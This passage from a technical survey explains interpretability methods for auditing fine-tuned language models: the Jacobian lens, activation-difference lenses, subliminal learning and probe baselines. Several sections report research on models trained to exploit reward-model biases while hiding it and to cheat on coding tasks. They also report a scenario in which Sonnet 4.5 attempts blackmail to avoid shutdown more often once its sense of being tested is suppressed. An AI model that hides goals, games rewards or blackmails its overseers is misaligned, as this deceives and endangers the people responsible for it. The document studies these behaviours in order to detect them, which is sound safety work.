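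Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version from October, the J++ lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that produce poor word lists. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. They report that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

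### Comparison with the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned, logit and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a concept that was neither in the text nor the next word, such as "Mars" in the planet question. They scored each lens by how high it ranked that concept at its best layer. The tuned lens came last, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and on passages that hinted at an unnamed concept, but substantial on the other four sets, including foreign-language prompts and planned rhymes.

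On the planet question, the logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. Below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while the Jacobian lens still gave sensible words. This is partly because the two lenses use different directions for the same token. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine between these directions rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the lenses still rarely gave the same top word. In the last few layers, the cosine approached 1 and the lenses' word lists became almost the same.

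*J-Space* (2026) reports a small independent run that fits this pattern. The run used the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" became visible in the logit lens only after layer 26.

*J-Lens*, a post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, where the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and the Jacobian lens's advantage may depend on size. Any test based on predicting the next token also favours the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three methods at that task. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this as a defect, since they designed the lens to show what a model is working with rather than what it is about to write.

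Both lenses add a constant to each token's score, and the GPT-2 post also found that this constant correlates with how common the token is ($r = 0.66$). Some words can therefore rank highly whatever the activation contains. The control words described earlier guard against this too.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the Jacobian lens on two models with planted traits. Marks and colleagues had trained the first to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The model had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

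At the start of the model's responses, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the middle layers. They appeared for recipe requests, where the model tends to add chocolate, but also for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misbehaving model.

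This is the most direct evidence that the Jacobian lens can find a learned trait that the logit lens misses, although it concerns only two words in one model. An auditor would also have had to notice them in a list whose top entries were mostly words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", which are normal at the start of a reply, so the comparison model was important. Even then, the auditor could have inferred from "reward" and "bias" what the hidden aim was about, but not that the model would put chocolate in banana bread.

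MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the second model to cheat on programming tasks, and it then misbehaved more widely. They first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and finally gave it safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested a copy from each stage and a copy with none of this training. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the lens's top ten on 40 ordinary programming requests.

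Forcing the response to begin with "I" and reading the lens at that word gave the strongest signal. On a request for a function to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed words such as "code" and "request" for the untouched copy, but "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" for the other three, although nothing in the request involved deception. No copy gave a signal on prompts unrelated to programming, where the model did not misbehave either.

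The copy from the first stage makes this result harder to interpret. It had been trained on documents about cheating but hadn't yet gone through the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat, and the deception words already appeared. They may partly reflect the subject of the documents. But reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, as one would expect if the signal were related to behaviour. A model trained on documents warning against the same tricks would be a useful control.

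*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis of its results. Suggestive words are especially easy to overinterpret. For example, "trick" would look like evidence of deception in a list from a misbehaving model, but would be unremarkable if the model were writing a card game.

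Gurnee and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by changing the activations of an unmodified Sonnet 4.5. They used a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. These words therefore corresponded to something in the activations that affected the model's behaviour.

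### What a list of single words can miss

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so words and phrases longer than one token appear in pieces. In the blackmail scenario, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". On a set of questions where the unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, the lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse on longer ones.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come next, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages. The direction for word $w$ is then

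$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu) ,$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word and $\mu$ the average for all of them. This is the classifier formula from the section on direction probes. The template lens recovered "blackmail" as a whole word, and its accuracy stayed about the same whatever the length of the concept. But it sometimes jumped to the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and it covers only words that someone has put on the list.

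A list of separate words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Owl" next to "avoid" could come from a model that favours owls or from one that has learned never to mention them. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while copying a sentence, it still reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, so "owl" could appear there even if the trait keeps owls out of the answer.

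Averaging can also hide traits, especially conditional ones. In the three-entry example, the later layers always added half of the third entry to the first. Suppose they do this only when the user writes in French, and only 1% of the prompts used to compute $J$ are in French. The number in the matrix falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the same shift now raises the margin by 0.015 instead of 1.5. The lens would barely show the preference, even on a French prompt where it strongly affects the answer. Computing a separate $J$ from prompts that meet the suspected condition might help. The J++ lens doesn't obviously solve this, because it still produces one matrix per layer, and its weights could discard the clusters in which the trait is active.

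### Content that the model does not put into words

Gurnee and colleagues call a representation verbalizable when the model could put it into words if the occasion arose. Most of what activations contain doesn't seem to be verbalizable in this sense. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions were active at once, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions could.

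The verbalizable part of a concept's direction is small, but it has a large effect on what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each of many concepts by subtracting averages, then split it into a verbalizable part, built from 16 of the lens's directions, and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the direction's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 with the full direction. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one concept for another in its activations. Swapping the verbalizable parts put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

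The remainder mattered more in factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, where exchanging it changed the answer in 28% of trials, compared with 61% for the verbalizable part. The 28% fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues stopped the remainder from changing the verbalizable part in later layers. An owl direction computed from examples may therefore overlap little with the lens's "owl" direction, even if both methods detect the preference.

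Other behaviour doesn't depend on the verbalizable part. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Viswanath reports a related result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text. When only the remainder of a concept's direction was added to the activations, the model denied noticing anything, but the remainder still had causal effects.

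A learned trait could work the same way. If a model has produced flattery in thousands of training conversations, flattering may be more like writing fluent Spanish than naming an author, so a word for it might not appear at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced until it is automatic.

The right prompt may still make such content appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to say how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same text. To test for an owl preference, an auditor could ask the model to predict which animal it would choose for a logo, and read the lens while the model processes the request. As with the secret-word models, this may fail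 if the model has learned to refuse such questions.

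## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can run them on the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. Most of what an activation contains has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and subtraction removes most of that. The auditor can then apply the logit lens or a direction probe to what remains.

### What subtraction removes

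Suppose a text about tax law contains the word "deduction". At that word, a model's activation holds information about the word itself, the grammar of the sentence and the subject, and an owl preference is at most a small part of it. The original model represents nearly all of this in the same way, so it cancels in the activation difference

$$\delta = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{orig}} .$$

Fine-tuning also changes how the model handles particular words and subjects, so the difference on a single text is noisy. Averaging the difference over many unrelated texts shrinks those changes and keeps whatever the fine-tuned model adds on every text. In the example below, activations have three entries, the third entry represents owls, and neither text mentions owls.

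| Text | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | (8, 2, 1) | (8.5, 1.8, 2) | (0.5, −0.2, 1) |
| Football | (−3, 6, 2) | (−3.4, 6.3, 3.1) | (−0.4, 0.3, 1.1) |
| Average | (2.5, 4, 1.5) | (2.55, 4.05, 2.55) | (0.05, 0.05, 1.05) |

The fine-tuned model's average activation has a cosine of 0.47 with the owl direction (0, 0, 1). That is hard to interpret because the original model's average activation already has a cosine of 0.30. The average difference between the two models' activations has a cosine of 0.998, so almost everything that fine-tuning added on both texts lies along the owl direction.

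A direction probe needs no adjustment here, but the logit lens needs more care because of the normalization. Applied to an average difference $\bar\delta$, it gives token $v$ the logit

$$z_v = \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot \bar\delta}{\text{rms}(\bar\delta)} .$$

If fine-tuning barely changes the size of the activations, the real change in the lens's logit for that token is about $\tilde u_v \cdot \bar\delta / \text{rms}(h)$. The two formulas rank the tokens in the same order but on different scales. If the difference is a twentieth of the size of a normal activation, a real change of 0.1 in the logit for "owl" appears as 2. So the ranking is informative, but the probabilities are not those of the model. Normalization also enlarges differences that are mostly noise, and the top token in the resulting list may not reflect anything learned in fine-tuning.

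Subtraction isolates what training added, which is usually more than the trait. The average difference can also include the training data's subject and format, and the axis described earlier, along which 24 fine-tuned versions of one model all moved. Averaging can dilute a trait that appears only under certain conditions, as it can with the Jacobian lens, so an auditor who suspects such a condition should average over prompts that meet it.

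### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues turned this idea into a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. They then translated the five averages into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, a method Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024.

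Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model to translate a vector into words. The auditor writes a prompt of repeated pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends it with a question mark. While the model processes the question mark, the auditor replaces its middle-layer activation with the average difference, scaled up to about the size of a normal activation. The model tends to continue the pattern, so its next word often describes what the inserted vector represents.

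Patchscope runs the inserted vector through the model's later layers, which the logit lens skips and the tuned and Jacobian lenses only approximate. It can therefore translate a direction that isn't aligned with output words at the middle layer, as long as the later layers convert it into one that is.

Words from the prompt can leak into the answer, so Minder and colleagues used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three. The answer also depends on how much the auditor enlarges the vector, so the researchers tried 30 sizes and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words. This selection could make almost any vector look meaningful, so the method needs a baseline.

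They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Another six were secret-word models like those described earlier, and the last was the cat model. They told a language model what each had been trained on and used it to judge how many of the top 20 words were relevant.

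With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the words were relevant at the best of the five positions. The model trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text had no special connection to finance. As a baseline, translating the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models without subtracting one from the other gave far fewer relevant words. This held for all three language models used as judges, although they agreed only moderately on individual words.

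The logit lens showed the same pattern less strongly, probably because the middle layer is early for a method that works only on directions aligned with output words. In a repeat of the analysis at four depths in two small models, the share of relevant words grew with depth and was highest at the last layer.

The third part of the method is steering. Minder and colleagues added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations at every position, as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model offered a "cozy cat coffee" and the steered financial model wrote about high-growth stocks. Steered answers generally resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than ordinary answers did. Steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse in later ones, so an auditor who wants both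 a word list and steered text may need two layers.

### What an investigating agent could find

A person who knows that a model was trained on cake recipes will easily see baking in a list of words. To avoid this, Minder and colleagues gave their results to an agent based on GPT-5 without telling it what the training was about. It received the words from both translation methods, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. In some runs it could also send questions to both models. A chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 questions. Another language model then graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

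| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is a lenient measure, because a grade of 2 required identifying only the broad topic. For a model with false beliefs about baking, "cooking" might have been enough. The right-hand column better measures whether an auditor would learn something useful. By that measure, the agent with activation differences succeeded with fewer than a third of the models.

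Most of these models had also learned facts or a game rather than a disposition. The traits of the cat model and the six misaligned models are the closest to those that concern an auditor. The agent identified the cat preference without asking any questions. Using only the activation results, it reliably noticed harmful training data or strange behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The chat-only agent did very well on the secret-word models, whose replies make it obvious that they are playing a guessing game.

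The auditor may not need the exact model that was fine-tuned. For five false facts in two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference therefore also included the effects of all the chat training. The traces of the false facts were weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

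### Why narrow training leaves such clear traces

Minder and colleagues take these results partly as a warning that the models may be unrealistically easy to audit, since training on 40,000 documents with false advice about cakes stands out so clearly from the effects of all the chat training. Every document in such a training set is about the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss, the penalty for predicting the next token badly, by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else.

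To test this explanation, they reset the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference to its value in the original model. With $\hat\delta$ as the average difference scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{tuned}} - \big((h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{orig}})\cdot\hat\delta\big)\,\hat\delta ,$$

which leaves every other direction as it was. This made three small models worse at predicting the documents they had been fine-tuned on. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant signal were a form of overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but resetting other directions had a similar effect there, so that result is hard to interpret.

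If narrow data causes the traces, broader data should weaken them. The researchers mixed web text into the 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. The Llama model also absorbed less of the false information when the data was mixed, so part of the drop came from weaker learning. This reduction in learning was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

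The misaligned models showed a similar result for something closer to a trait. Mixing unrelated conversations into the harmful advice weakened the traces, though the agent still got higher grades than the chat-only agent with 50 questions. The models remained misaligned, and the subject of the advice affected how misaligned they were far more than mixing did. Trace strength is therefore a poor measure of trait strength, since mixing can weaken the trace a lot and the trait only a little.

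The word lists and steered text revealed almost nothing about broad training. In comparisons between the base and chat versions of three models, they mostly did no better than the baselines. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B, such as "under the circumstance", which nobody could connect to the training data without access to it.

They also examined three versions of a Qwen model that accepts images, which other researchers had trained on biomedical, food or remote-sensing pictures. The traces of this training were faint. An agent that saw only the activation results still described the training better than the chat-only agent did, but its advantage disappeared when it could ask the two models five questions. Because it could send only text, it described imaginary pictures to them, got similar answers from both, and often dropped a correct first guess.

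Low-rank adapters don't explain the traces, which were slightly stronger when the researchers updated all the weights instead. In one fully fine-tuned Gemma model, relevant words appeared even without subtracting the original model.

### One trait through both methods: subliminal learning

The cat model differs from the other 32 because its training data didn't mention cats. Cloud and colleagues trained it to demonstrate subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. A teacher model with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any that refer to cats and fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

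Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, investigated how numbers could carry such a preference. Their teacher was an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Gemma-3-4b-it with a system prompt that began "You love cats." They filtered its number sequences strictly, instructing a language model to flag, among other things, the number 9, because of a cat's nine lives, and 99 97 116, the character codes for "cat". They then fine-tuned students on 10,000 of the remaining examples, using low-rank adapters. Across six runs, the Qwen students answered "cat" to questions about their favourite animal 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model. The effect was much weaker in Gemma.

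They describe the transfer with two vectors. Write $h(s, x)$ for a model's activation on a number prompt $x$ with system prompt $s$, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Then

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big] ,$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big] .$$

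The teacher vector is a trait direction, computed as the difference between mean activations on prompts with and without the liking for cats. The student vector is the average change in activations from fine-tuning. Taking the cosine between the two vectors therefore applies a direction probe to that change.

Blank and colleagues averaged this cosine over all layers and tracked it through the first 1,000 training steps. It rose steadily for every trait they tested. For clean students, which they trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral system prompt, it stayed at about 0.1. This is a better baseline than zero, because both vectors come from number prompts and could overlap for reasons unrelated to cats. To remove such overlap, they also subtracted the average vector across traits from each teacher and student vector. Afterwards, vectors for the same trait were still similar, while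 those for different traits typically had cosines near zero.

A high cosine doesn't show that the vector causes the preference, so they intervened on each vector in two ways.

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Add it to the original model | The original model shows the trait much more often |
| Student | Reset the student's activation along it to the original model's value | The student loses more than half of the behaviour |
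| Teacher | Add it to the original model while it writes numbers, with no system prompt | A new student trained on these numbers acquires the trait |
| Teacher | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | A new student acquires almost none of the trait |

The last two rows are more surprising. Adding a single vector to the model that writes the numbers is enough to pass on a liking for an animal, and removing that vector stops the transfer even though the system prompt remains.

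The same interventions worked when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and with several sizes of adapter. They also worked with a teacher that had learned to like cats through fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers, which is closer to the situation an auditor faces. Its students were less affected and chose cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Adding the student vector to the original model produced 58% of this preference, and subtracting the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

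In the main Qwen experiment, however, adding the student vector didn't fully reproduce the preference, and resetting it left part of the preference in place. Blank and colleagues also chose different layers and strengths for different interventions, so an auditor who had to pick one layer in advance might see smaller effects.

### When a model learns the vector but not the trait

Subliminal learning fails for some animals. To find out why, Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector for each of 16 animals and measured how often the original Qwen model chose the animal when they steered it with that vector. They then trained a student on numbers from each teacher. The rate at which the steered model chose an animal correlated with the rate at which the student chose it, at 0.752 ($p < 0.001$). Steering never made the model choose raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student learned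 to prefer them either. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student acquired that preference only with longer training; it didn't have it after two passes through the data but did after ten.

Llama and OLMo models gave similar results. Steering can exaggerate a preference. When it was strong enough, these models named the animal even when asked for their least favourite, so the researchers counted only steering strengths at which this happened less than 10% of the time. Part of the correlation may still reflect how readily a model names each animal in the first place, which could affect both rates.

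To separate the effect of the vector from that of the trait, Blank and colleagues next dropped the system prompt and created teachers by adding a vector to the model's activations while it wrote numbers. Some vectors represented a style or theme, such as pirate speech, Shakespearean language or happiness. Two others, for baby talk and Gen Z slang, were weak, and the steered teacher showed the style less than 20% of the time. The rest were random vectors or randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder.

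The students learned all of their teachers' vectors, including the random ones. Within 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between each student's activation difference and its teacher's vector was above 0.5. By the end of training, the students also predicted their teachers' number sequences better than the original model did. But a student acquired a recognizable style only if its teacher's vector could produce that style when added directly to the original model.

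Random vectors transferred without producing a trait, but this is partly true by definition, because a random vector doesn't correspond to any trait that a researcher could test for. The weak vectors are better evidence that a vector can transfer without its trait. They came from prompts about real styles, and students learned the vectors without learning to write in those styles.

A direction probe gives an auditor only limited evidence that a model has learned a preference. Suppose a fine-tuned model's activation difference from the original has a cosine of 0.5 with an owl direction, while clean models score 0.1. That is good evidence that training moved the model along the direction. A steering test, which adds the same direction to the original model, would help to show whether the fine-tuned model also learned to prefer owls. If steering never makes the original model choose owls, the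 fine-tuned model may have learned the vector without the preference.

The training method also matters. When Blank and colleagues updated all the weights of three models instead of using adapters, none acquired an animal preference beyond what the original already had. Vectors still transferred, though less strongly, with cosines above 0.3. The preference also failed to transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, but did transfer with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Nief and colleagues have since reported that stochastic gradient descent can work with the right settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

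A teacher's vector can come from training instead of a system prompt. In a variant called subliminal steering, Morgulis and Hewitt train a vector to make the biased answer as likely as possible, which strengthens the transfer. Because the vector is trained for that purpose, a persona vector computed from ordinary examples might have a low cosine similarity with it.

### Why the numbers themselves may look normal

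A vector such as the one for cats changes a model's output in ways that are meaningful to any reader, such as more mentions of cats, and in ways peculiar to the model, such as slight changes in how often it produces certain numbers. The filter removes the first kind of change. According to Blank and colleagues, the second kind remains in the data and the student learns the vector from it, which makes the meaningful changes reappear in the student's output.

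This would explain why the trait doesn't pass between different models. The cat numbers from Qwen2.5-7B raised the preference for cats by 65.7 percentage points in another copy of the same model. In Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 points. For the same reason, an auditor who inspects suspicious training data with a different model may find nothing.

Zur and colleagues proposed another explanation, token entanglement. On their account, raising the probability of certain number tokens also raises the probability of an animal's name, so a student trained to write those numbers becomes more likely to write "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning still happened after they removed the entangled numbers from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that the student never says "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, as it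 might if training had only made the word more likely.

An informal logit lens test on Llama 3.2 1B gives another reason for doubt. Prompting the model to love an animal raised that animal's logit relative to a neutral prompt, and this gap widened by an average of 0.18 per layer across ten animals. For the 50 number tokens supposedly most entangled with those animals, the gap widened by only 0.03. The test used prompts in one small model, without fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about what a student learns.

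*Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, uses both a direction probe and the logit lens, and the two seem to give opposite results. The researchers projected numbers from a dolphin-loving teacher onto a persona vector for liking dolphins, and the projections were indistinguishable from those of neutral numbers. But when they applied the logit lens to a trained student, the animal appeared in the intermediate layers at the marker that opens the user's turn, before the student had processed any of the user's message.

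These results are compatible because the projection measured whether the training numbers looked related to dolphins, while the lens measured what the student represented after learning from them. A probe might also have detected the animal in the student, and the lens might have found nothing in the numbers.

Numbers with normal projections can still teach a model to like dolphins, possibly because an activation mostly reflects what the model has already read, while training depends on how well the model predicts what comes next. Blank and colleagues measured prediction loss for cats and found that adding the teacher vector to the original model reduced its average loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about 32% of the reduction from restoring the full system prompt. They also calculated that training on cat numbers would push the activations slightly further along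 the teacher vector than training on neutral numbers would. Small pushes in a consistent direction can add up over thousands of examples.

The projections could still help select numbers that would strengthen a preference, even though they couldn't identify which numbers came from a dolphin-loving teacher. For animals where subliminal learning had failed, Boonbandansook and colleagues sorted the numbers by their projection onto the vector for liking that animal. Training on the half with higher projections produced the preference, while training on the lower half reduced it below the original level.

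*Persona vectors* reported that a similar measurement on training data could predict changes in a model's character. An auditor can try this before training, but data that looks normal can still pass on a trait, as the dolphin numbers did. After training, the more direct test is to project the student's activation difference onto the trait direction and compare the result with a clean student's.

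## Checking that a detected trait is real and affects behaviour

A cosine of 0.1 between a fine-tuned model's activation difference and an owl direction doesn't by itself show that the model favours owls. A model without the preference might score just as high, or the direction might track something merely correlated with owls. Even if the direction does represent owls, the model may not use it. It makes sense to check these possibilities in this order because only the last check requires changing the model's activations.

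### Comparing with the right baseline

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017. A cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from zero, and two random directions would have a cosine at least that far from zero about twice in a billion tries. Yet Blank and colleagues also found cosines of about 0.1 for clean students, whose teacher had no particular preference for any animal.

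The random baseline is too low because activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. If the owl direction and the activation difference were random directions within the same 100 dimensions, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable.

Directions for different traits can also share a large component. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used six teachers, each with a different trait in its system prompt, and found that the six trait directions had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another. The students' changes had a cosine of 0.63 with their own teacher's direction. This doesn't show which trait each student learned, because the cosine with a wrong teacher's direction would have been at least 0.55 if the rest of each change was unrelated to any of the traits. The researchers then subtracted the average within each group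 of three traits, which did separate the traits. The cosine fell to 0.31 for the right teacher and −0.15 for the other two. Three centred directions add up to zero, so a student that moves towards one tends to move away from the rest, and the negative value doesn't mean that students avoided the other traits.

An auditor therefore needs to compare the suspect model's score with the scores of clean models, fine-tuned from the same original in the same way on similar data without the trait. The auditor also needs to compare it with the suspect model's scores on directions for unrelated traits, computed from prompts in the same format. Suppose the suspect model scores 0.30 on the owl direction and the clean models score 0.10. This suggests that the suspect model has the trait, unless it also scores 0.29 on the directions for pirate speech and formality, in which case it has probably just changed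 more than the clean models did.

The number of clean models limits the strength of the evidence. If $k$ out of $n$ clean models score at least as high as the suspect, a simple estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1} .$$

With three clean models, $p$ can't fall below 0.25, however far the suspect scores above them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

### Ruling out surface cues

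A probe can beat these baselines by detecting something other than the trait. If 90% of the flattering examples are about poems and 90% of the frank ones are about essays, a probe that only recognizes poems will be right 90% of the time. Its accuracy will fall to 50% on a test set where the examples about poems are half flattering and half frank, and so are the examples about essays.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) had a similar problem with its labels. Jia and Mu had Gemma-2-9B solve problems step by step, inserted an error into one step and let the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. They first sorted the continuations with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of a correction. But some of the inserted errors contained such words, so the labels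 partly reflected the kind of error. A probe matched these labels 99.9% of the time, but the same kind of probe on the same activations reached only 75.0% after a language model relabelled the unclear cases.

One test that needs little compute is to train the same probe on the average of the prompt's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. If the probe is as accurate there as at layer 12, the words alone are enough to explain the result. This test is unnecessary when the auditor compares two models on identical text, since the probe can't use the words to distinguish them, although it might still use the subject of the fine-tuning data.

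*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control tasks mentioned earlier, which measure how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed, so "owl" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

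| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have got most of its score by memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

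Shuffling labels independently across examples is a weaker test than a control task. No probe can predict such labels on new examples, however much it relies on surface cues, so the test mainly catches mistakes such as the same example appearing in both the training and test sets. A control task needs random labels that follow the suspected cue. For flattery, the auditor could give each poem a random label and keep it wherever that poem appears. If the probe predicts these labels well, it can distinguish individual poems, and the auditor should test it on poems that weren't in its training set.

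*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control gives every position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, so they had learned more than position. Their average AUROC advantage was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

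Even a selective probe can detect the wrong property when two properties usually occur together. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe for grammatical categories. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may recognize the word and get the category as a by-product. Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction and predicts the activation from a list of known features. If $U$ is the share of the activations' variance that the features leave unexplained, then

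$$\text{contribution of grammar} = U(\text{words}) - U(\text{words and grammar}) .$$

The difference is zero if grammar adds nothing to what the words already explain. In BERT, an older text model, and in versions of the speech model wav2vec2, grammar contributed less than words but still more than zero. Grammar's correlation with words therefore didn't fully explain why probes could detect grammar.

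In wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but the encoding probe showed that speech sounds contributed more to the activations. An auditor could use the same method to check whether flattery helps explain the activations once the text's subject, length and quality are accounted for. The result depends on how fully the auditor describes each feature, and it shows only an association.

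The auditor should also test the probe on new prompt formats, because Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes were nearly perfect on prompts like their training data and much worse on other prompts. The most useful new examples separate the trait from its usual signs, such as a sincere compliment for a good poem, or a request about owls sent to a model with no preference for them.

### Steering and ablation

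The auditor can test whether the direction affects behaviour by steering with some strength $\alpha$ or by ablation, which in its simplest form removes the component along the direction:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \hat v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v .$$

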